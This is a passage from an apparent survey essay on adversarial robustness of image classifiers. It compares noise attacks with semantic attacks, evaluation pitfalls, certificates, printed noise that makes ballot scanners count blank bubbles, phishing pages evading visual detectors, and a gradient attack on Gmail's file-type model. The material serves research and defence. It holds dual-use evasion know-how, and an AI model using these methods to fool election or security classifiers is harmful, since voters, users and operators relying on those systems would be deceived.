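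The paper gives the same break-even share, 7.1%, for a real comparison between an undefended network and one defended by adversarial logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training. The comparison used an attack of only ten steps. A stronger attack would probably reduce the defence's gain, which would raise the break-even share.

Goodfellow's criteria do not rank noise above semantic changes. An attacker who draws random lines across a digit or tries random rotations can also find errors within a few tries, without knowing the model's internals. His dissent shows that rarity is no reason to ignore noise attacks, but a developer still has to compare how easily an attacker could carry out each kind of attack.

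### A test that can prove a defence wrong

The noise test is also practical because testers know the correct answers in advance. If a photograph shows a dog, every picture within 8/255 of it shows a dog too. One labelled photograph therefore supplies a practically endless number of labelled test pictures that nobody has to check. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation. Checking the more elaborate semantic attacks can require a study with human judges, like the one by Fazlija and colleagues.

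The gradient also makes it easy to search the allowed changes. Rando and colleagues note that automated attacks on image classifiers outperformed people and consistently found worst cases. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes norm limits as tractable but incomplete, and recalls two simple checks on any evaluation.

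1. Give the attack more computation. It should do at least as well as before.
2. Remove the limit on the change. The attack should now succeed, because it could replace the dog with a picture of a cat.

If a defence appears to survive the second check, the attack is not working properly. Gilmer and colleagues suggest a similar check that compares attackers with different powers. If an attacker with full access to the model appears to do worse than one who sees only its outputs, the full-access attack has missed inputs that fool the model.

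Researchers have used such methods to refute many defences, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes the main cases. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A later group examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and got around those seven. Another group tested thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020 and broke them all.

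A defence obfuscates gradients when it makes them useless to the attacker without removing the harmful patterns. It might round the pixel values or alter each picture at random. PGD then fails to find the harmful patterns, so the defence looks strong. But an attacker can still find them by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation or by averaging the gradient over many random alterations. Schwinn and colleagues say that a few such techniques were enough to break most defences.

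Researchers continue to design new attacks against published defences. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) shows that adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, can bypass leading defences that alter a network's output scores but leave its label unchanged. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) presents an attack aimed at defences that give a network extra "dummy" classes. Researchers proposed these defences in 2024 as a way to gain robustness without losing accuracy.

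Supporters think this record shows that the noise test exposes false claims, but Gilmer and colleagues saw it as a warning about the test itself. Finding the exact worst pattern is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in every case, so they did not expect mistaken scores to be eliminated completely. They proposed measuring accuracy on families of random transformations that the developer has kept out of training, though they concede in a footnote that random changes are a weaker test than searched ones.

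Many of the mistakes were avoidable. According to Schwinn and colleagues, evaluators often refuted a defence with standard attacks that already existed when its inventors published it. Software can also cause errors. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks and scored each by how close it came to the best results of all the attacks combined. One automated version of PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. A developer who used the second library could have mistaken a weak network for a strong one.

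AutoAttack can also be improved. Scionis and colleagues tested ensembles of attacks on 13 defences that they hadn't used to design the ensembles. In ℓ2 tests over a range of budgets, their smallest ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the defences. It used 4,000 passes through the network per picture, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 at a single budget.

A weak attack can miss noise patterns that fool a network, which can make the network's score too high but never too low. Once an attack finds such a pattern, anyone can check that it works. Failing the noise test is therefore a sound reason to reject a model, but passing it is a weaker reason to trust one.

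Some semantic tests are even more conclusive. Mohapatra and colleagues found the exact worst case for whole-pixel shifts of a small picture by checking every shift, which took about a second. Noise has thousands of independent values, so there is no comparably quick way to check every case. Noise is therefore not uniquely measurable, since simple semantic changes can be measured too. A grid search can't cover every value of a continuous setting such as an angle, so testers need a mathematical proof for those changes.

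### Guarantees against noise

Such a proof, called a certificate, guarantees that no allowed change, even one nobody has thought of, can alter the network's answer for a given picture. The largest budget at which that answer holds lies between the largest budget with a certificate and the smallest budget at which an attack has succeeded.

Interval bound propagation follows a range of pictures through the network at once. If a pixel has the value 0.50 and the budget is 0.03, the pixel lies between 0.47 and 0.53. The method calculates the lowest and highest value each unit in the next layer could take, and repeats this until it reaches the label scores. If the lowest possible score for "dog" is above the highest possible score for every other label, no noise pattern within the budget can change the answer. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the method may fail to certify a robust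 network. Cullen and colleagues add that it requires changes to training and takes too much time and memory for complex networks.

Randomised smoothing works with almost any network. It classifies many copies of the picture, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ a cautious low estimate of the share of votes for the winning label, and p₂ a cautious high estimate for the runner-up. The answer cannot change for any pattern whose ℓ2 length is below

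r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so r is about 0.64. That is more than the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10. Because the shares come from a sample of votes, the guarantee holds only with high probability, and it applies to the voting procedure rather than to the original network.

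A third approach limits how much the network's outputs can change for a given change in its input. It can be ten times faster than smoothing, but it often guarantees robustness only to smaller perturbations and works with fewer kinds of network.

Cullen and colleagues stress that a certificate does not show that an answer is right. A classifier that calls every picture a dog would receive a certificate for each one. If an attacker has already altered a picture so that the network calls it a cat, that wrong answer may also receive a certificate. They also warn that attackers who can see the certificates can rule out places to search for a successful attack, and recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. Certified wrong answers are much less of a problem in testing, because developers know the correct labels and can count only the certified answers that are correct.

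Current defences offer only modest guarantees against adversarial noise. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that smoothing typically guarantees robustness only to changes smaller than those a person would fail to notice, and that it takes substantial computation. It concludes that no current defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness against the attacks that matter for deployed systems handling both images and text.

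### Guarantees against semantic changes

Certificates for semantic changes weaken the claim that only robustness to noise can be measured rigorously. Mohapatra and colleagues showed in 2019 how to obtain these certificates with tools made for noise. Because a noise verifier can't handle a change of hue directly, it has to let every pixel vary independently over the range of values the change could produce, which includes many patterns that no change of hue would create.

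A noise verifier can also check semantic changes if an extra layer is added in front of the network. This layer contains the original picture, takes the amount of semantic change as its input, and passes the altered picture to the classifier. The combined network has one input, such as the shift in hue, instead of thousands of pixel values, so the verifier can place limits on that single number.

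The layer has to use operations that the verifier understands. One is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. The formula for brightness and contrast cuts off pixel values at 0 and 1. If z is the value before the cut-off, the layer can compute the final value as

ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

If z is 1.2, the result is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, so the formula correctly cuts off values above white. A sum of ReLUs can also reproduce hue changes exactly, because the red, green and blue values each rise, stay level or fall in straight lines as the hue moves around the colour wheel.

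Rotation is harder to verify, because a pixel's value can change abruptly as an edge passes over it. These verifiers also cover every blend of the pictures in the range. A blend of one picture at widely different angles may look like something else, which makes a correct guarantee for the whole range impossible. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore divided the angles into steps of half a degree, and each step into 100 parts that shared most of the calculation.

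For a small network trained on German traffic signs, the certificates covered rotations of up to 31.53 degrees on average, while a grid search found the first harmful angle at 33.43 degrees on average. The certificates therefore captured nearly all the robustness the network could have had. They were much looser for a small CIFAR-10 network, at 10.65 degrees compared with 30.81 from the grid search.

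*GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) extended randomised smoothing to a wider range of changes. Smoothing carries over easily when two changes in a row amount to one change of the same kind, as when a shift of three pixels followed by a shift of two makes a shift of five. The classifier can then vote over randomly shifted copies of an image, and the formula used for noise gives the largest safe shift.

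Zoom blur and pixelation do not combine in this way. Hao and colleagues trained a second network to imitate such a change, and added random noise both inside that network and to the strength of the change. The noise inside the network makes up for the part that doesn't combine, but it weakens the guarantee, which they reduced further to allow for errors in the imitation. On CIFAR-10, their classifier gave certified correct answers for 45.3% of pictures under pixelation up to a set strength. None of the earlier methods they compared could certify any. An attack designed for the classifier left it 49.2% accurate, so the certified figure was close to the measured upper limit.

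Newer work tries to cover changes that have no formula. Some researchers represent them as movements inside an image generator. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) represents a change with text prompts and calculates how far it can go before the model's answer changes. The guarantee is exact for the change as the prompts represent it, so its practical value depends on how closely that representation matches what happens to real photographs.

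One advantage noise certificates still have is that they cover every pattern within the noise budget, including those nobody has imagined, while a semantic certificate covers only the transformation it describes. As Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged, no known function can decide whether an arbitrary change preserves a picture's content. A developer who can list the likely changes, such as camera tilt or room brightness, can test each of them as strictly as noise, but semantic certificates offer no protection against changes missing from the list.

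## Whether noise attacks produce unrealistic images

A common reason for ranking noise below semantic changes is that noise attacks produce unrealistic images. "Unrealistic" can mean three things:

- The picture looks wrong to a person.
- A camera would almost never take it.
- Nobody could produce it by altering a real object, because the pattern would not survive printing or photography.

An image with a small amount of adversarial noise usually looks normal, but a camera would almost never produce it. Only experiments can show whether the noise can exist outside a computer in a given setting.

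### Whether people notice the noise

Bhattad and colleagues showed workers an original photograph and an altered version for three seconds, then asked which was real. For two standard noise attacks, workers picked the altered version as real 50.6% and 49.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the two apart.

Noise is easier to spot at larger budgets. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people recognised most pictures as altered at budgets of 4/255 and above, and more than 80% at 8/255. This suggests that noise at 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 budget, is easier to see than many papers suggest. But *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) found that when workers judged faces, the majority answer was right for only 47% of pictures at a budget of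 10/255, and for 68% at 25/255. Those workers could also answer that they couldn't tell, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Gilmer and colleagues say that detection also depends on how long people look and whether they have a reason to search for changes.

Noise attacks also leave visible artefacts when they have to fool a robust network reliably, according to *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019).

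Still, visible noise gives an attacker away only if somebody is checking for tampering, and it doesn't excuse the classifier's mistake.

### Why pixel norms measure visibility badly

Researchers chose small budgets to keep changes hard to see, but a norm is a poor measure of what people see. Suppose the left half of a 32 by 32 pixel picture is black and the right half is white. Moving the edge between them one pixel to the left turns a column of 32 pixels from black to white, and hardly anyone would notice. A white block of 4 by 8 pixels in the middle of the black half would be obvious, but it also turns 32 pixels from black to white, so all four norms give the two changes the same size.

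Both changes are also far over the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, by a factor of about 32 in ℓ∞ and nearly 20 in ℓ2.

Swain, Kumar and colleagues point out in *SPAT* that the ℓ2 norm treats pixels as independent, so it ignores how changes fit together. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a set of photographs that are all the same ℓ2 distance from one original but look very different from one another. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that a change with a small norm can remove an important edge and greatly alter what people see. Some changes within an attack's budget even alter the correct label.

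Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, had people rate attacked pictures and reported that the norms do not correlate with human judgement. They also tested fifteen other measures as possible replacements. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) limited how much an attack could change a picture using LPIPS, which compares how two pictures activate the internal layers of a neural network and weights the differences to match human ratings. However, an attacker can also fool the network that LPIPS relies on. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that imperceptible noise often reverses which of two pictures such a metric rates as closer to a third.

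Even among pixel norms, the usual choices may not be the best. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) varied the exponent p between 1 and 2. Values from 1.3 to 1.5 best balanced concentrating the noise in few pixels with making it vary smoothly, both of which researchers associate with lower visibility.

Norms match human perception poorly, but none of this evidence shows that images with adversarial noise look unrealistic. The mismatch is therefore a reason to add semantic tests rather than to drop noise tests.

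### Pictures that a camera would almost never take

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and most combinations of those values look like static. Photographs of real objects make up a tiny part of the possibilities, and gradually changing the object's pose, lighting or shape could turn one photograph into another. Researchers call this connected set of plausible images the data manifold, and its intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways to move within it. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) estimated this dimension by three methods, which gave values from 9 to about 32 for CIFAR-10 and from about 13 to 38 for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. The estimates are rough, but all are far below the number of pixel values.

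Haldar and colleagues use a simple drawing to explain why this gap matters. Suppose all the training data lie on a few line segments on a sheet of paper. Training forces the classifier to label points on the segments correctly but doesn't constrain its labels elsewhere on the sheet, so the boundary between two labels may run close beside a segment, where a short step sideways crosses it. For a two-layer network and simplified data, they prove that the attacker needs smaller changes as the number of unused dimensions grows, and that the ℓ∞ change needed approaches zero. Raising a picture's resolution without adding useful detail therefore makes the model easier to attack.

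Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether noise attacks move pictures off the manifold. They built a dataset by having a program rotate, shift, shear and scale the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, so they knew exactly which pictures were possible. After attacking a picture with PGD, they searched for the nearest picture the program could have made. It was almost always the original, which means that the noise had moved the picture away from the manifold at nearly a right angle. The random noise from a real camera would practically never match the pattern that the attacker computed.

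An attacker can also look for errors on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues did so as follows.

1. For each class, train an encoder that turns a picture into a short list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder that turns the code back into a picture.
2. Encode the picture under attack as a code z.
3. Use the gradient to find a small change ζ to the code that makes the classifier err on the decoded picture. In symbols, maximise L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y) with ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η, where f is the classifier, dec the decoder and η the limit.
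4. Decode the new code.

The resulting changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover, made sense to a person. They were significantly harder to find than noise patterns. Using a separate decoder for each class is meant to keep the correct label unchanged, but how well this works depends on the quality of the decoder. Swain and colleagues warn that changing the code of an ordinary autoencoder can turn a picture into a real member of another class, in which case the classifier's new answer is right.

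An on-manifold error is a test error that an attacker found by searching, since the same picture could have appeared in the test set. Stutz and colleagues confirmed this link by training networks on between 250 and 40,000 pictures. With more pictures, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, while the success rate of noise attacks barely changed. Training on on-manifold examples also lowered the test error, especially when there were few training pictures. Training on the most harmful rotations, shifts, shears and scalings lowered it too, and helped more than training on random ones.

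If the data already contain objects at many angles, rotating a picture moves it along the data manifold, and robustness to rotation is mostly a matter of ordinary accuracy. More data and more varied data should then improve it, whereas extra data alone apparently doesn't improve noise robustness. Work on semantic robustness can therefore be useful even if no one attacks the model.

Engstrom and colleagues' tests of random augmentation showed that good average accuracy is still not enough against someone who searches for the worst case. The manifold also depends on the dataset. If every car in the training data is upright, a real photo of a car on its roof after a crash lies off the manifold.

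Noise attacks may not be purely off-manifold either. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, found the directions in which each class of CIFAR-10 pictures varies most and least. An ordinary network's accuracy fell to 12% under noise confined to the 500 directions of greatest variation, and to 22% under noise confined to the 500 of least variation. They concluded that on-manifold attacks are stronger. But 500 directions is many more than the 9 to 32 dimensions that Haldar and colleagues estimated, and much of that noise may therefore have been off-manifold too. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), by contrast, off-manifold attacks needed much smaller changes than on-manifold ones.

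### Whether noise survives printing

Noise that a camera would never record by chance may still work if an attacker prints it. The largest test so far concerns elections. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, studied classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. Their attacker knows the classifier and controls a ballot printer. The attacker adds faint noise to one candidate's blank bubbles so that the machine counts them as filled. An earlier study, *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), had already fooled such classifiers with printed ℓ∞ noise, and the new one compared six kinds:

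- automated versions of PGD under the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms
- a plain ℓ0 attack
- an ℓ0 attack that also caps the change to each pixel
- an ℓ0 attack whose cap depends on how much the picture varies around each pixel.

The attacks targeted four classifiers, from a simple linear model (an SVM) with 2,001 parameters to CaiT, a transformer with about 57 million. For each attack, a panel of six election-security experts looked at printed examples and voted on which budget was imperceptible. Kamal and colleagues then printed bubbles on an office laser printer, scanned them, aligned the scans and passed them through a network that removes printing noise. They repeated this for every attack, classifier and budget, for a total of 144,000 altered bubbles.

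The table gives the percentage of bubbles that each classifier read correctly at the budgets the panel chose, first for the digital file and then for the printed version.

| Classifier | No attack, printed | ℓ∞: digital / printed | ℓ1: digital / printed | ℓ2: digital / printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 97.7 | 50.0 / 58.3 | 50.0 / 60.3 | 50.0 / 55.2 |
| VGG-16 | 97.2 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 50.0 / 70.8 | 0.0 / 94.6 |
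| ResNet-20 | 97.6 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 97.1 | 0.0 / 98.9 |
| CaiT | 99.4 | 50.0 / 54.0 | 49.9 / 50.1 | 49.8 / 50.3 |

A score near 50% is worse than it looks because half the bubbles were blank, and the attacks often turned all of those into votes while leaving the filled half correct.

The ℓ1 attack worked best in print on three of the four classifiers, including ResNet-20, and ℓ2 worked best on the SVM. But ResNet-20 misread only 2.9% of the bubbles after printing, compared with all of them in the digital ℓ1 test. All three ℓ0 attacks left printed accuracy above 91%. Kamal and colleagues found that the successful patterns were not the ones the printer reproduced most faithfully, so it remains unclear why ℓ1 noise survives printing best.

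They also calculated how many altered ballots could change a result. Suppose 100,000 people vote, with 50% choosing candidate B, 48% choosing A and 2% leaving the race blank. Noise in A's bubble turns a blank ballot into a vote for A. It makes a ballot for B look like a double vote, which they assume officials would discard, and it doesn't affect a ballot for A. Each altered ballot therefore shifts the margin by 0.52 votes on average. Cancelling B's lead of 2,000 takes about 3,850 altered ballots, and by their formula, giving A a 95% chance of winning takes about 4,800. These figures assume that the noise always works, which is nearly true for CaiT but far from true for ResNet-20.

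A ballot in a scanner is an easy target for an attacker because it lies flat under even light. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) tested adversarial patches, which are conspicuous printed patterns, against object detectors. The patches lowered the detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66 when pasted into the digital picture, but only to 0.90 when printed as stickers. Printing altered 99.34% of the pixels, and pixel values in the camera's picture kept changing even in controlled conditions. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) explains that physical attacks are often conspicuous because they have to work under changing light, pose and distance. Faint noise is therefore a credible threat to scanned documents but a much weaker one to cameras on the road.

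### Attackers who submit files

An attack doesn't need to be physically realistic when the attacker controls the picture file. *A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023) separates digital attacks, which edit the picture directly, from physical ones, which have to alter the object in front of the camera. Someone who uploads a banned picture to a website can set every pixel, so they can use a noise pattern that a camera would never have produced.

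The noise may still have to survive processing after the image is uploaded. Bhattad and colleagues found that JPEG compression cut the success rate of an iterative noise attack from 100% to 12.7%, while one of their colour attacks still succeeded 52.3% of the time. Neither attack was designed to withstand compression, but an attacker who expects it can account for it when computing the attack.

### Semantic attacks that look unnatural

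Many semantic attacks are no more realistic than noise. In the same three-second test, workers chose Bhattad and colleagues' colour and texture attacks as the real photograph 40.6% to 47.6% of the time, less often than they chose the noise attacks. Bhattad's group also called Hosseini and Poovendran's early hue shifts unrealistic and easy for people to spot. A camera would rarely produce those shifts, because they recolour the grass, the sky and the dog all at once, which no ordinary lamp would do.

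Later attacks are designed to look more natural. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes two, ColorFool and Natural Color Fool, that use the picture's content or realistic colour distributions. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) used twelve photographs to compare several attacks built on image generators. One replaced large parts of the content, others left visible artefacts, and two kept the content and layout intact.

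A slightly tilted photograph is realistic in all three senses, because it looks normal, cameras often produce one, and making one takes no skill. Anyone who dismisses noise as unrealistic can argue for testing tilt on the same grounds, but would also have to dismiss the early hue shifts.

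## What attackers do to deployed systems

Attackers may never use an attack that works in an experiment, as printed noise did on ballots. Records of real incidents are the best evidence of what attackers do. Studies of deployed systems come next, because researchers can see what gets past a detector that people rely on, although they often have to guess what the attacker intended. Laboratory demonstrations only show what an attacker could do. Most of the available studies deal with web pages, files or network traffic, and few with photographs of dogs or road signs, so a developer can learn more from them about attackers' habits than about any particular image classifier.

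### Reported incidents

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems. They found no incident that came from an adversarial example or involved computing a gradient. The paper grew out of a 2022 research seminar where people from industry had remarked that "real attackers guess".

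A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none happened, because a victim has to notice an attack, recognise what it was and report it. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* that AI security incident reporting still lacks practical standards. Noise attacks probably go uncounted more often than crude ones. A moderator who later sees a banned picture with a stripe across it can tell what the uploader did, but a picture with faint noise looks like an unaltered one that the filter happened to miss.

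*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) mentions an earlier survey in which practitioners reported real cases of evasion, which means altering an input to fool a trained model. Evasion includes restyling a logo as well as adding computed noise, so we can't tell from those reports which kind attackers prefer.

Later papers mostly repeat the 2023 finding instead of testing it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) write that there are very few cases of real adversaries using gradients to harm a production system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about software that detects intruders on computer networks, cites Apruzzese's group as saying there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker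 using gradients to avoid detection. It adds that outsiders can't see such a model's gradients and aren't meant to be able to query it.

### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

The best field evidence comes from phishing, in which fraudsters copy a company's website to steal passwords. Some of the detectors that fraudsters have to evade are image classifiers, which compare a screenshot of a page, especially its logo, with pages from well-known brands. If a page looks like PayPal's but has a different web address, the detector flags it.

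Apruzzese and colleagues found nothing in the incident records, so they asked a security company for data from its deployed detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts then had to review. The vast majority were simply unlike anything in the training data. The team picked 100 of the remaining pages, and two researchers inspected each one and inferred how it had evaded the detector.

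| Apparent tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Obscured "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tactics. Most of the tactics are semantic changes. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, such tricks have been known for decades and still work against deep learning. But a page with no logo gives a logo classifier nothing to recognise, so training it on more kinds of logo wouldn't help.

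The researchers saw no sign that anyone had used gradients, but their sample was poorly suited to finding such attacks. It contained only pages that left the detector uncertain, so a noise attack that made the detector confident a page was harmless would never have reached the experts' queue. A person looking at a screenshot can also see a stretched logo but could easily miss faint noise. Apruzzese and colleagues concede this in their presentation, where they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". They call for forensic methods that could detect such attacks afterwards.

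Even when a tactic is visible, the intent behind it is partly guesswork. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) reused the 100 pages in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* and note that only the attackers could confirm what they intended. A blurry logo may be a deliberate trick or just a badly copied file. Apruzzese's group attributed most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted. The difference hardly matters to the developer, because the detector has trouble with a blurry logo either way. The 100 pages are therefore better evidence of how a deployed classifier fails than of what attackers intend.

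Attackers can also keep the classifier from seeing the real page. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied phishing messages that had passed every security layer and that staff at five companies reported over ten months. To analyse them, the researchers had to build a tool that overcomes cloaking, which hides a site's real content from automated visitors. Neither semantic robustness nor robustness to noise would help a detector that receives the wrong page.

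### A larger collection of phishing pages

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran detectors from published research on 451,514 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023. They reviewed 6,000 misses by hand, 1,000 for each of six detectors. For the four detectors that rely on logos, visible changes accounted for between 35% and 76% of the misses. Outdated logos alone made up 19% of the misses for one detector, Phishpedia, though a phisher who uses an outdated logo may not be trying to evade detection.

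In the remaining misses, the logo looked much like the real one. Sometimes the detector had examined the wrong part of the page. In other cases it found the logo but gave it a similarity score below the threshold for a match. Phishpedia's threshold is 0.83, and 190 of the 206 such pages that Ji and colleagues analysed scored between 0.6 and 0.83. They suggest that these scores could indicate deliberate manipulation too subtle for people to notice.

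This is the closest either phishing study comes to finding computed noise in real use, but the evidence is weak. A resized or slightly outdated logo could easily fall within the wide range from 0.6 to 0.83. Ji and colleagues had also retrained the detectors themselves, so no phisher could have computed noise against those exact models.

They then ran a controlled comparison. They took the genuine pages of 110 brands, gave them look-alike web addresses, and altered the logos either visibly or with standard noise attacks. The table shows the percentage of pages that two of the detectors still recognised as phishing.

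| Change to the logo | Phishpedia | PhishIntention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 23.9 |
| Rotated | 65.9 | 22.8 |
| PGD noise | 58.3 | 20.0 |
| Letter case changed | 35.6 | 11.1 |
| Font changed | 34.7 | 13.2 |
| Blurred | 32.2 | 9.2 |
| Removed | 11.4 | 0.8 |

PhishIntention catches fewer phishing pages throughout because it also checks whether a page asks for login details, which reduces false alarms. Blurring the logo or changing its font hurt both detectors far more than PGD did, so a phisher who can edit an image would gain little from learning to compute gradients. But rotation did less damage than noise, so developers can't assume that every semantic change is more dangerous.

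The comparison probably understates the effect of noise. Ji and colleagues pasted the noisy logos back into full screenshots, and the detector had to find and crop each logo before comparing it, which may have weakened the noise. But a real attacker would face the same obstacle. Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) observe that most earlier studies attacked a single neural network instead of a complete phishing detector, which leaves out such obstacles.

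### Whether altered pages still fool people

A phishing page has to get past the detector and then deceive a person. If visible changes made victims suspicious, phishers would have a reason to prefer invisible noise. Yuan and colleagues tested this with 470 people in the United States, who each rated how legitimate 15 screenshots looked. Seven of the screenshots showed legitimate pages. For the rest, half the participants saw ordinary phishing pages and the other half saw altered ones, including some of the real phishing pages that had been difficult for the commercial detector in July 2022.

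Ordinary phishing pages fooled participants 49% of the time, and real evasive pages fooled them 37% of the time. A phisher with an evasive page would therefore need about a third more visitors to catch the same number of victims, which is a small disadvantage if the detector would always block the ordinary page.

The evasive tactics may not have caused the difference. The ordinary pages came from an older collection, and the makers of the evasive pages may have been less careful. Participants who explained their answers about the evasive pages mentioned text, layout and what the page asked for more often than the logo.

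For a more controlled test, Yuan and colleagues altered a set of phishing pages themselves to get past their own detector. Participants caught 85% of the pages with added typing errors, but only 50% of those with a new background image, 53% with extra pictures at the bottom and 56% with a visible password. None of the last three figures differed significantly from the 51% for ordinary phishing pages. Of 89 comments on the pages with a new background, only three mentioned the background.

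These results support the earlier claim, which rested on hypothetical scenarios, that an attacker often doesn't have to hide a change. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so people in everyday life would probably notice even less. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) had earlier tested people without warning them about phishing, using 18 pages that had evaded part of a real detector. But it included no ordinary phishing pages for comparison, so it can't show whether evasion makes a page less convincing.

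### Queries, feedback and time

Many noise attacks on a model whose internals are hidden work by trial and error. The attacker submits a picture, sees the model's output, adjusts the noise and tries again, often hundreds of times. Facebook's spam detector, another of the systems that Apruzzese and colleagues describe, makes this difficult. It has four layers, and the outer ones are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The final decision combines several layers and takes time, so a spammer may never learn which change worked. Little spam gets through, and spammers have to put in great effort to achieve even that.

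Facebook's layers hinder anyone who needs many attempts, whatever kind of change they make. But someone who blurs a logo can often guess that the blur will help, whereas a noise attacker has to compute the pattern from the model's gradient, estimate it from many of the model's outputs, or take it from a similar model.

Apruzzese and colleagues also analysed a public contest from 2021. The entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing.

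The slower team did better by the contest's measure, but a criminal who needs a page online quickly might well prefer the faster team's method. Researchers usually count queries and ignore the attacker's working time. Apruzzese's group identified 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. A noise attack that needs very few queries can therefore seem easy even if a specialist spent weeks preparing it.

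Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to find out how much access attackers have. Only 4.1% described a system that outsiders could attack with full access to the model. A larger share, 34.6%, described a system that let outsiders at least submit inputs and see the results.

About 37% of participants allowed outsiders no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit. Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with 11 published black-box attacks, eight of which needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of participants had set a limit in that range, but about a quarter allowed at least 1,000 queries or set no limit, which would be enough for all but one of the attacks. Black-box noise attacks are therefore feasible against a sizeable minority of systems, even though the usual white-box test assumes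 access that attackers rarely have.

The 4.1% may understate exposure. Nearly half the participants said they take a model from elsewhere and train it further on their own data. An attacker who can download the same starting model could use it to compute noise that might also fool the finished system. Grosse and colleagues warn that participants could report only the channels they knew about. The survey also covered every kind of AI system, not just image classifiers, and it measured opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks.

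Practitioners' priorities are a less reliable guide. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that they worry most about poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and about theft of their models, while most research on attacks deals with evasion. But it also cites interviews in which 24% of practitioners had never heard of any of the common attacks, so those practitioners can't have considered noise attacks and decided they were unimportant.

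### A gradient attack on Gmail's malware filter

The most serious evidence on the other side comes from Nasr and colleagues, who tried, with Google's permission, to send malware through Gmail. Scanning every attachment with every tool would be too slow, so Gmail first identifies the file's type and then passes it to a suitable scanner. One of the programs that identify the type is a neural network called Magika. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the file may never reach the PDF scanner.

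Google had published Magika, and Gmail was running the same version, so anyone could compute the gradients of a model in a working security system without breaking into it.

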